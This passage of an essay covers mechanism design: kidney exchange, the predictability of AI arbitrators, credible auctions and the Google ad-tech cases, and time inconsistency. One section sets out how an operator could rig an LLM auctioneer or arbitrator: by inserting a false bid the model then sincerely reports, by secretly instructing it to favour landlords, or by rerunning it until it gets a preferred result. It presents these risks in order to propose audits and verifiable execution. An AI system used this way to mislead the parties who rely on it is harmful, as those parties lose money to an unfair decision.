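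Britain, the Netherlands and Canada go further and require hospitals to use a single national exchange. This stops hospitals from withholding pairs, provided that the operator can enforce the rule. A hospital could still disguise an internal swap as two ordinary donations, or stop doing exchanges altogether. Suppose a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and can match 30% of its pairs itself, while the national exchange can match half. If it is free to choose, it will enter its pairs if this costs less than $10,000 each. If the law bans internal swaps, it will enter them at any cost up to $25,000. Above that, it will do no exchanges, and the patients it used to match will go without transplants. A subsidy for each pair entered would reduce that risk.

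## Predictability of decisions

The deferred acceptance algorithm is short enough that anyone with the families' ranked lists, the schools' priorities and the lottery numbers could work out a city's school assignments by hand. Nobody can work out by hand how a language model will decide a deposit dispute. If Ana rents a flat from Ben, she can read the lease and the operator's instructions to the model, but she has to guess how the model will apply them to her.

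A supplier who calls its model consistent may be promising Ana very little. The model might give the same answer whenever it gets the same file, but a different answer if somebody rewords the file or the supplier updates the model. Even a model that never changes its answer may give one that Ana could not have predicted from the rules.

### Four tests

Repeatability means that the same file gets the same answer every time. To measure it, an operator runs the AI on the file many times and finds the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If Ana wins 14 of 20 runs and Ben wins 6, the score is 70%.

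Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used this measure on 500 hard questions, each distilled from a US appeals case in which one of the judges dissented. They ran every question 20 times on three models from 2024, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. The answers may vary because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. Lukassen and colleagues' repeat rates of 91% to 98% suggest that newer models are more consistent on easier material.

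An operator can also make decisions more repeatable by running each case many times and taking the majority result. If Ana wins 70% of single runs, two single runs produce the same winner only 58% of the time, but two majority votes of 21 runs each agree about 95% of the time. The result then depends less on chance, but voting doesn't help Ana work out from the lease that she will win.

A referee is robust to wording if it gives the same answer to the same facts however they are phrased. A referee that ruled for the tenant whenever the file had an even number of letters would be perfectly repeatable, but correcting one spelling mistake could reverse its decision. An operator can test for robustness with a version of the swap test, in which several people reword each file without changing the facts. The operator then measures how much more often the winner changes across the reworded versions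 than across repeated runs of the same file.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) gives an example from a Florida divorce. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. GPT-3.5 was twice as likely to complete the phrase "the ___ filing" with "first" as with "second", but five times as likely to complete "the date of the ___ filing" with "second" as with "first".

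Version stability means that a case gets the same answer after an update. The operator can keep an archive of past cases, run them through the old and new versions, and count the answers that change, noting whether the changes favour one side. A small archive can miss changes. If none of 200 independent cases changes, the true rate of change could still be about 1.5%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases.

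Foreseeability means that a party could have predicted the answer from the rules. The operator has to test this with people, by giving tenants, landlords or their lawyers the rules and a set of case files and asking how likely the tenant is to win each case. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is 90% sure each time and right nine times in ten scores 0.09. If experienced lawyers score close to 0.25, parties can't plan around the decisions, however consistent the model is.

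Foreseeability, meaning that someone who has read only the rules can predict the decision, is the property to ask for. If the rules settle a case and the referee always follows them, its decision will also stay the same across repeats, rewording and updates. A referee that always found for the landlord would be just as consistent, but a tenant who had read only the rules would not expect its decisions. Suppliers are more likely to report the other properties because they can measure them without involving any parties.

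### Rules and standards

How well a party can predict a decision also depends on whether the referee applies a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, defines in advance what counts as a violation. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves whoever judges the case to decide that afterwards.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in 1992. A rule takes more work before the event, because somebody has to study the road and choose a number. Under a standard, a judge has to work out afterwards what was reasonable in each case, and drivers who want to obey it have to work this out too, or pay a lawyer to tell them. But a standard can fit unusual cases, whereas a speed limit of 30 penalises a careful driver who does 35 on an empty road and permits another to do 30 in thick fog.

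Suppose an arbitration company has to decide how much landlords may deduct for cleaning. A detailed schedule of charges costs $50,000 to research and write, and each dispute costs $20 to decide. A standard allowing "a reasonable amount" costs $5,000 to write, but each dispute costs $320 to decide. The schedule costs $45,000 more at the start and saves $300 per dispute, so it pays for itself after 150 disputes. If a language model cuts the cost of applying the standard to $50 per dispute, the schedule saves only $30 per dispute and pays for itself only after 1,500 disputes.

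Using AI to make decisions with less effort therefore strengthens the case for standards, unless AI also reduces the effort of writing detailed rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts both "computable standards" and "dynamic rules". A speed limit that dropped automatically in fog would be a dynamic rule, and drivers could still read it on a sign.

On moving day, Ana has to choose whether to pay a cleaner $200, so she needs to know then what the referee will consider reasonable. An inexpensive decision later comes too late to help. If the operator lets her ask the same model beforehand, she can plan around its standard almost as if it were a rule. This works only if the answer doesn't depend on how she words the question and the version she asks is the one that later decides.

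### Judges and models on the same cases

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and made the lower court's decision either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had responded in the same way. The judges had been influenced by the portrayal but not by precedent, and changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it imitate them.

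The original experiment is a good test of whether human judges' decisions can be foreseen. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked law professors to predict the results, and the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. But the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so a lawyer who prepared by reading them would have concentrated on the wrong factor. However, the precedent was weak, and the sample was only 32 judges, or about eight for each version of the case.

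Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested rules against standards. It gave a newer model, GPT-5, a car accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided. The judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, while South Dakota has a standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in this case pointed to the parties' home state. The experiment also varied whether the case file made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

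GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every case, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Both models did as well under the standard as under the rule. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Accuracy is a poor measure of predictability, so the judges' 52% accuracy does not show that their decisions were random. Spamann and Klerman's 2023 summary of the original study, *Law Matters*, reports that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the place-of-accident rule instead. If all the judges had applied that rule in both states, they would have been right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, or right about half the time. A lawyer who knew of the habit could still have predicted every decision. The real judges were less consistent, and even under a seemingly clear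 rule their decisions were less predictable than the researchers had expected. The abstract of Klerman and Spamann (2022) reports "at best weak evidence that the law matters", from judges who had 50 minutes and realistic materials.

For a party who wants to foresee a decision, the models' record is much better than the judges', but it comes from a problem whose answer a good student could look up. Many disputes reach a referee because they have no such answer. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's harder cases, which divided the judges themselves, the older models agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time. Nobody should expect a high score on such cases, and a party could not have foreseen much from the rules, whether a judge or a model made the decision.

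*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where following the rule seems unjust. It reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than people's. But while people balanced law against justice, the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

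One sentence in the operator's instructions could therefore decide a case, and parties who haven't seen it can't foresee the result. Publishing the instructions takes almost no effort and would probably improve foreseeability more than a better model would. Precedents may be less useful to the parties. Supplying them had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments, although precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. Perhaps the rule alone already determined the outcome in Katz and Zamir's cases. Until someone tests this directly, an operator shouldn't assume that a model will follow its own past decisions just because they are in the file.

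### Departures from the rule

Posner and Saran do not think the models' obedience makes them better judges. In a passage of *Judge AI* that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also think GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it, unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that models learn the "official story" of law from written opinions, without access to what really influences judges.

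The argument is right that no one who writes a rule can foresee every case, and that a referee that never departs from the rule will sometimes do something its author would have hated. Suppose the arbitration company allows a deduction for damage unless the tenant has dated photographs from the day she moved in. Ana took them, but a thief stole her phone, and a neighbour who helped her move confirms that the stain was already there. Most human arbitrators would find a way to excuse her from the photograph requirement.

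The experiments are weaker evidence that judges depart from rules wisely. In the war-crimes appeal, judges were swayed by a portrayal of the defendant that the researchers had designed to be legally irrelevant, and they did not defend its influence in their reasons. In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy. Many of the departures in that case replaced a flexible standard with an older, more rigid rule, which looks more like habit than mercy. *Silicon Formalism* makes a fairer point, that a decision it counts as an error under a standard may be a legitimate use of the discretion the standard allows.

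Katz and Zamir's models stopped following the rules when told to be fair, so that instruction is not an easy remedy for rigidity. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. An operator can do better by writing down the exception, for instance that a tenant who lost her photographs through no fault of her own may rely on a witness instead. Ana can then foresee the exception as well as the rule.

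Consistency also makes errors harder to detect. If one of fifty arbitrators deciding deposit disputes misreads the rule on photographs, the other forty-nine will disagree, and somebody may notice. If one model decides all the disputes, the same misreading affects every tenant, and there are no conflicting decisions to reveal it.

### Are models fit to interpret legal texts?

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that models are not yet ready for any use in judges' chambers. They criticize lawyers and judges who ask a model what a contract or statute means. They say this method has a reliability gap, because irrelevant details change the answer, and an epistemic gap, because nobody has shown that the answer measures legal meaning.

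Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT said yes, but when they put the same questions to GPT-3.5, it said no. They traced the difference to chance wording in the model's first reply. If its list of examples ended with "other features", it was three times as likely to say yes as no to the trampoline question. They also reran a study's analysis of whether a man-made disaster can be a "flood" under an insurance policy. They kept the models and data but varied two technical settings that the original study had not discussed, and got four different results.

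The examples are convincing, but they come mostly from models several generations old. GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case is strong evidence that a newer model can ignore an irrelevant detail, since its answer changed with the law and not with who was more sympathetic. However, the experiment did not test rewording, and it did not vary technical settings as the flood example did. The reliability objection therefore now has little force for disputes that a clear rule decides, but still has some for close ones.

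The epistemic gap is harder to test because a disputed contract has no known correct answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) addressed this by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking laypeople, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Lawyers recovered 59% of the terms and language models 88%. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. When the researchers rewrote contracts to support a different term, the predictions changed accordingly, so the models were not relying only on what such contracts usually contain.

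This is serious evidence against the view that models only produce plausible prose. It is less conclusive for a referee, because both parties had agreed on the hidden terms. If Ana and Ben never thought about who pays for the photographs lost with a stolen phone, or silently hoped for different answers, there is no hidden term to recover.

Evidence is mixed on whether models interpret ordinary words as people do. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes a study in which Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to a Harvard professor, the results show that models do not interpret texts like people. But people also differ from one another. Using data from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, *Generative Gap Filling* calculates that three leading models of 2025 were between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer,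 while the typical individual was 21 to 23 points away.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone cannot make a model a judge, because adjudication requires a good-faith process of reasoning. Their example is Paul, an octopus that became famous for "predicting" football results by choosing between boxes of food. A judge who let an octopus pick the winner of a case would not be judging, even if the octopus always picked correctly. This is a reason to doubt a model's authority, but not its predictability. A tenant deciding whether to hire a cleaner could plan around a reliable decision-maker whether or not it reasoned in good faith.

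They also warn that an operator can make a method reliable by arbitrarily fixing the model, settings and wording, but that each arbitrary choice makes it less clear what the method measures. This is a problem for a court seeking the true meaning of a statute. It matters less when two parties only need a settled way to resolve later disputes, just as drivers only need to agree on which side of the road to use. But the parties have to choose before either knows whom the choice favours. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment, because models differ in how they treat a broken contract. A landlord who writes the lease could try several models and name the one that favours landlords.

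### When the model changes before the dispute

A lease may last two years and a supply contract ten, which is longer than most models stay on sale. The Florida divorce shows how replacing a model can reverse the answer. In an earlier paper, Arbel and Hoffman had given the prenuptial agreement to OpenAI's davinci-003, which made "second filing" more than 100 times as likely as "first". By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues checked the result, OpenAI had withdrawn that model, and the replacement it recommended made "first" more than twice as likely as "second". A couple who had relied on the old model's answer would have got the opposite answer from the new one, even though their agreement had not changed.

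A model can be retired within months of its release. Debevoise's *Which OpenAI Model for Legal Work?* (2025) reported that, after the launch of GPT-5, business users of ChatGPT kept access to most older models but lost GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high. OpenAI had released both that spring.

*What is it like to be a Judge* treats changes to a model as a fundamental objection to giving AI judicial authority. It argues that a human judge remains the same accountable person over time, while a supplier may retrain or replace a model before anyone hears the appeal. The point about accountability has some force, but human judges also retire and die, and appeals go to different judges on purpose. Their decisions stay predictable across such changes because the statutes and past opinions remain available to everyone. When a supplier withdraws a model, the parties lose their only way to find out how it would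 have decided.

Arbel and Hoffman propose treating a model named in a contract like any other outside standard that a contract adopts, such as an industry's rule book. If the contract doesn't specify a version, they would have later versions apply automatically, and parties who want the version from the day of signing would have to say so. Some contracts already specify editions of other texts, such as a settlement over concussions in American football that ties diagnoses to particular editions of a psychiatric manual.

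Updating a model differs from revising an industry rule book, because the committee that revises the rules publishes its changes, and traders can read them and object. A model update can reverse the answer on a particular clause without anyone knowing, including the supplier. Automatic updating would therefore be a poor default for most parties unless somebody runs the version test first. A contract could let a new version take over only if it changes the winner in no more than, say, 2% of an agreed archive of cases and doesn't favour one side. If the new version fails, a human arbitrator would decide.

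Freezing the version has drawbacks too. A clause that names an exact version is useless once the supplier withdraws that version, so the parties would need a downloadable model and someone to keep a copy running. They would also be stuck with that model's mistakes. A dispute under a ten-year contract signed in 2026 could be decided by a model that everyone else had abandoned years earlier.

Legislatures have a similar problem when they change the law, and they often apply the new law only to later events. An arbitration company could do the same, using each new version of its AI for contracts signed after that version's release and keeping the old one for earlier contracts. For two-year leases, the company would have to keep each version running for two years after the last lease signed under it, plus the time tenants have to bring a claim.

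## Commitment when the operator could gain by cheating

Ana can plan around a rule only if the operator will follow it when she can't check. If she bids $100 for a painting in a second-price auction and Ben bids $80, she should pay $80. But the operator can charge her $99 by claiming that someone else bid $99, and she can't check whether that's true.

Some auctioneers do cheat like this. Akbarpour and Li quote one from Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid every time, even when the runner-up had bid far less. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids, to make demand look stronger.

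### Safe deviations

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer promises to follow certain rules and then speaks to each bidder separately. A safe deviation breaks those rules, but whatever the bidders' true values are, each bidder sees something an honest auctioneer could also have shown them if the other bidders' values had been different. Charging Ana $99 is safe because an honest auctioneer would have charged her the same if Ben had valued the painting at $99. Charging her $101 would not be safe, because a second-price auction never charges the winner more than her bid.

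The innocent explanations don't have to agree with each other. Suppose a middleman promises to pass on a seller's price and take a 10% commission. The seller asks for $100, the middleman quotes the buyer $120, and the buyer accepts. The seller sees an ordinary sale at $100 and the buyer sees one at $120, so the middleman can keep the extra $20 as long as the buyer and seller never talk.

Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer earns at least as much on average by following the rules as by any safe deviation. Even a selfish auctioneer has no reason to cheat in a credible mechanism. They also show that the auctioneer has fewer safe deviations when bidders share information. If Ana and Ben know that they are the only bidders and compare notes, the $99 has no innocent explanation.

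### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li prove that an optimal auction in which only the winner pays can't be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once. An auction is optimal if it earns the seller the highest possible average revenue when bidders act in their own interest and can stay out. The proof assumes that bidders' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution, which must meet a technical condition called regularity. Each common auction format has two of the three properties.

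| Auction | Sealed-bid | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. The auctioneer can't charge Ana more than $100 without her noticing, and selling to Ben would bring in only $80, so its best safe option is to follow the rules. But Ana now has a reason to bid less than the painting is worth to her.

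In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Ana's best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches her value. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, which makes the best reserve price (the lowest price the auctioneer will accept) $50. When Ben, the last rival, drops out at $80, an honest auctioneer sells to Ana for $80. A dishonest one could invent another rival and push the price to $85, but there is only a three in four chance that Ana's value is above $85, so average revenue would fall to $63.75. In the sealed-bid version, the auctioneer has already read Ana's bid of $100 and can invent a rival bid just below it without risking the sale.

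This works only if the reserve price is right. With no reserve, Ben might drop out at $20. The auctioneer could then use fake bids to push the price to $50. Ana would pay that five times in eight, so the auctioneer would earn an average of $31.25 instead of $20.

Credibility also depends on what the operator wants. Akbarpour and Li assume it wants revenue from the auction. An operator who preferred Ben for some other reason could tell Ana that someone had outbid her, even in a first-price auction. A city running a strategy-proof school match could give a seat to an official's child and tell another family that a child with higher priority had taken it.

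### Locking bids in advance

An ascending auction can take many rounds, which is too slow for selling an advertisement while a web page loads. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) get a similar guarantee in two rounds by using cryptographic commitments. Ana first sends a scrambled version of her $100 bid, which reveals nothing about the amount, and later sends the key to unscramble it. She can't find a second key that would turn it into a different amount.

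In the first round, all the bidders send locked bids and the auctioneer forwards them to everyone. In the second, the bidders send their keys and the auctioneer forwards those too. To claim that someone bid $99, the auctioneer must therefore have locked in that bid before reading Ana's.

This isn't enough, because some bidders may never send their keys, and the auction has to continue without them. If the auction ignores unopened bids, the auctioneer can lock in a fake bid at every whole dollar from $1 to $150, wait for Ana's key, and open only the fakes below $100, so that Ana again pays $99.

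Ferreira and Weinberg propose a fine for each unopened bid, paid to the winner by whoever submitted the bid. With a fine of $10, the auctioneer in this example would owe Ana $510 for the 51 unopened fakes and gain only $19 from the higher price. An auctioneer who planted fewer fakes would owe less, so the fine has to be large enough to make planting any number of fakes unprofitable on average.

Such a fine exists if the hazard rate of bidders' values never falls as the price rises. The hazard rate at price x is f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f(x) is the density of bidders who value the item at x and 1 − F(x) is the share who value it at more than x. The even spread from $0 to $100 meets this condition. For distributions where very high values are somewhat more common, a fine can bring the gain from cheating as close to zero as the designer likes, but not always to zero. For some distributions that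 are still regular, no fine works even with a single buyer. The method is therefore riskier for goods that occasionally attract a very high bid.

The guarantee also assumes that the auctioneer can't break the cryptography. With unlimited computing power, the auctioneer could open a locked box to show any bid, so this auction isn't credible under Akbarpour and Li's original definition. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) offers a definition that assumes limited computing power, in which a deviation is safe if all honest participants' programs accept the result. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the locked-bid approach to sales with several winners.

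### What the seller knows and what the buyer reveals

Akbarpour and Li's first-price result assumes that bidders know the right reserve price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption by giving the seller a private cost, such as what a house is worth to its owner. The paper proves that no sealed-bid auction can then be both optimal and credible.

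In their example, with amounts multiplied by 100, Ana and Ben each value the item at $100 or $200 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either $0 or $70. The optimal first-price auction lets them bid $100 or about $167 if the cost is $0, but accepts only $200 if the cost is $70. Suppose the cost is $0 and Ana bids $167. An honest seller gets $167 whatever Ben does. A dishonest seller can tell Ben that the minimum is $200. Half the time Ben pays it, and otherwise the seller still has Ana's bid, so the seller's average revenue rises to about $183. Ben can't detect the lie because a seller with a cost of $70 would have told him the same thing. But bidders would come to expect the trick and bid less, so the seller would be worse off than one who could make a binding promise.

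Announcing the reserve price publicly makes the first-price auction credible again, since the seller can't then quote Ana and Ben different reserves. An ascending auction is credible even without an announcement, because a seller who has an offer from Ana does best by asking Ben to beat it and then returning to Ana, as the auction's rules already require.

*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) questions a different assumption, that Ana will refuse to pay more than she bid. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly, each should bid half their value. When Ana bids $50, the auctioneer can work out that the item is worth $100 to her. It can then offer her the item for $99 under another company's name, and she will accept because that is better than going without.

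Sornwanee considers platforms that learn what people want from ordinary conversation and can change their rules before using what they have learned. With a single buyer whose value is uniformly distributed, such a platform can sustain only a fixed price that does not depend on what the buyer says. This is a narrow result from a very simple model, but it is a good reason not to tell a shopping chatbot how much one is willing to pay.

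### Cheating in advertising auctions

When somebody opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space before the page finishes loading. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in the trade publication Digiday that some companies running second-price auctions raised the price floor after the bids came in. With bids of $100 and $80, a late floor of $99 raises the winner's price from $80 to $99, just as an invented bid of $99 would. According to the report, the practice persisted because neither the website nor the advertiser could see all the data, so they would have had to compare records to catch it. Ferreira and Weinberg write that a desire for transparency led major exchanges to switch to first-price auctions.

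The court findings against Google concern a different kind of cheating. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she found dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions in Google's favour. One was "Last Look", which let Google's exchange see the best price from rival exchanges before settling its own. DLA Piper's *New York federal court applies broad preclusive effect* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a second federal judge adopted the Virginia ruling in lawsuits by publishers and advertisers.

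Google ran the auction and also owned one of the exchanges competing in it, so it had goals beyond the revenue from a single sale. Switching to first-price bidding doesn't solve that problem, because an operator that can see a rival's bid of $80 can enter $80.01 through its own exchange. It then wins at close to the lowest price that would beat the rival, and the rival learns only that it lost.

Advertisers can partly protect themselves by changing what they report. In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), both of Google, study an advertiser who suspects that the platform will raise its floors after seeing the bids. Suppose a visitor is worth $10 to the advertiser, and that 5 visitors are for sale at $5 or less and 10 at $10 or less, with prices evenly spread. If the advertiser enters a maximum bid of $10, the platform can raise the floor to $10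 and take the whole benefit. An advertiser who expects this does best to bid $5, which buys 5 visitors at $5 each and leaves a gain of $25.

The advertiser can instead set a target average cost of $5 and let the platform's software buy as many visitors as possible. With no floor, it buys all 10 for $50, for a gain of $50. If the platform raises the floor to $4, the software can afford only 8 visitors at that average. The platform's revenue then falls from $50 to $40, so it has no reason to raise the floor. The platform also earns twice the $25 it would get from the advertiser's cautious bid.

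Mehta and Perlroth find that advertisers who distrust the platform still prefer the target when there are several of them, but could not determine how this affects the platform's revenue. They also show that an honest platform can lose an arbitrarily large amount if bidders wrongly believe it will cheat. An honest operator therefore has its own reasons to pay for a way to prove its honesty.

### A language model as auctioneer or arbitrator

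A language model that chats separately with each bidder is in almost the same position as Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer on the telephone. The operator could instruct it to tell every winner that the next-highest bid was a dollar below theirs. The model could do this in thousands of sales at once, with a different plausible story for each bidder.

Some models might refuse to lie, since their developers train them to be honest. But the operator can instead add a false bid of $99 to the list the model reads. The model then applies the second-price rule correctly and sincerely tells Ana she owes $99. A model's honesty protects her only from lies it can recognise, and she can't see whether it would have refused to tell those.

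An operator can cheat more easily in arbitration, because a vague standard allows more innocent explanations for a biased award. Suppose landlords bring an arbitration company most of its business, and it secretly instructs its model to resolve doubts in their favour. If the published standard allows "a reasonable amount" for cleaning, a tenant who loses a close case can't distinguish the award from one an honest arbitrator might have made. She could check it herself if the rule were a fixed charge per room.

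The operator can also cheat if the model gives different answers on different runs, by running a dispute repeatedly and keeping the answer it likes. If the landlord would win 30% of single runs, the chance that he wins at least one of ten is about 97%. The tenant receives one decision with its reasons, and both are genuine output from the promised model. Akbarpour and Li point out more generally that fixing a mechanism's random choices in advance leaves fewer innocent explanations, and so fewer ways for the operator to cheat.

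### Remedies

Publishing the code shows the parties what rule the operator has promised to follow. The US government asked for this in the Google case, along with the sale of Google's exchange. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google would have had to publish the logic that makes the final choice of advertisement, and that an expert estimated this would take 24 months of work. Judge Brinkema rejected both proposals in September 2026. In the separate case over Google's search monopoly, PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that Google has a narrower duty to disclose changes to the auctions.

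Published code would have helped outsiders find built-in favouritism, but it doesn't prevent invented bids. If the real bids are $100 and $80 and the operator adds a fake bid of $99, a correct second-price program will charge the winner $99 instead of $80. Outsiders also can't tell from the code whether the operator ran it. The same is true of a downloadable language model with published instructions, unless the parties also have the complete case file and can rerun the model on it.

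Logs can fill part of this gap, but only if the operator can't rewrite them or show different versions to different people. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén et al., 2026) describes an ascending auction in which any participant can recompute the result from broadcast messages and so detect any departure from the rules. The method needs a channel that reliably delivers the messages to everyone, and it reveals some information that bidders might prefer to hide. An operator's private log offers much less protection, since the operator could add the $99 bid to it.

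A third-party auditor can see what both Ana and Ben saw, and can ask whether a real person with $99 made the other bid. Mehta and Perlroth mention financial-control audits as one way to give advertisers confidence in a platform, although they don't model them. They also suggest that bidders monitor results over time and run experiments. For example, an advertiser could randomly vary its winning bids across many similar spaces. In an honest second-price auction, raising a bid that already wins shouldn't change the price, so a price that keeps rising with the advertiser's own bid is evidence of cheating.

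The Google case will test outside supervision on a large scale. The court left the company intact and ordered what the Department of Justice (2026) describes as close integration between Google's products and its rivals'. Montoya reports that a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. The judge also rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation, which may make customers less willing to complain.

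The government had presented evidence that Google came up with new tactics whenever it dropped an old one. The government had also asked for bans on specific practices, such as delaying rivals' bids and altering the signals they receive. A monitor who only checks for banned practices will miss new ones, so the monitor also needs enough data to see who wins and at what price.

Verifiable execution goes further than an audit by giving the parties evidence that a particular program produced a particular result from particular inputs. The evidence can be a mathematical proof, which takes far more computing than the decision itself, or a signed statement from a secure chip, which takes less computing than a proof but requires trust in the chip's maker. Either could show that an arbitration company used the promised model and instructions on the files that Ana and Ben submitted.

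The company could still run the case ten times and supply the evidence for only the run it prefers. To prevent this, the parties need to fix the model's random choices before anyone sees a result. Ana and Ben can each lock in a secret number along with their files and reveal it later, and the sum of the two numbers determines the random choices. Neither can steer the result without knowing the other's number. Someone who refuses to reveal their number creates the same problem as an unopened bid, so there has to be a penalty for refusing. The company also has to fix the order in which the computer adds numbers, so that rounding doesn't change the answer.

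In an auction, even perfect evidence of this kind doesn't show that the $99 came from a real bidder. It works better in a two-party dispute, where Ana and Ben can read each other's files and sign the complete set before the model sees it. They also need to read the model's instructions, because the evidence would be just as valid if the model had been instructed to resolve doubts in favour of landlords.

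## Commitment when an exception would do good

Locked bids and audits can stop an operator from cheating for its own gain. But an honest operator may also want to break its rule when doing so would help somebody and would seem to hurt nobody in that case. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best rule to announce may not be the best one to follow once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it affects even a government with no selfish motives.

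### Houses on a flood plain

One of their examples is a government that would rather nobody lived on a certain flood plain, but would protect any houses built there. Suppose 100 families would each gain $30,000 by building on the plain instead of elsewhere. Floods would do $80,000 of damage to each house unless taxpayers spent $5 million on a levee. Once the houses exist, the levee is worth building, because it prevents $8 million of damage. Families who foresee this build there, and society ends up $2 million worse off, since the levee costs $5 million and the families gain only $3 million. If they were sure the government would never build the levee, they would live elsewhere and society would avoid that loss.

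The government in this example goes wrong because it decides after the families have built, when its decision can no longer affect where they live. This happens even though the government isn't short-sighted and, as Kydland and Prescott assume, knows exactly what each policy will do. Let x be what people do first, p the amount the government later spends on flood defences, and S(x, p) the resulting welfare. A government that decides afterwards takes x as given and chooses p so that ∂S/∂p = 0. A government that can bind itself beforehand also counts the effect of its policy on what people do, and chooses p so that ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0. Case-by-case decisions leave out the second term however well the government makes them, so a more capable AI that decided case by case would have the same problem.

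Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even if all households are identical, so it doesn't depend on people wanting different things. Patents are a familiar case where society does bind itself. Once an invention exists, everyone would be better off if anyone could copy it, but few people would invent things if they expected the government to cancel their patents.

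### School places in Amsterdam

In 2015 Amsterdam began to assign secondary-school places by deferred acceptance, with a separate lottery at each school. Some pairs of children would have preferred each other's places, and more than 30 parents sued the schools' association for the right to swap. They wanted the court to treat the first year as a trial and ban swaps only from the next. Families had already submitted their ranked lists of schools, so allowing swaps that year couldn't have led anyone to lie about their preferences.

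Suppose three schools have one place each. Ana's first choice is the music school and her second is the science school. Ben and Cara both put the science school first and the music school second. The music school's lottery ranks Ben first, then Cara, then Ana. The science school's ranks Ana first, then Cara, then Ben. Deferred acceptance gives Ana the science place and Ben the music place, and sends Cara to the third school. Ana and Ben would both gain from a swap. But Cara ranks ahead of Ana at the music school and ahead of Ben at the science school, so she could fairly ask why they should have those places instead of her.

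The judge refused to allow swaps, partly because they would harm children higher on the waiting lists. The judge also thought that the rules had been clear, and that allowing swaps once would make the system unusable in later years.

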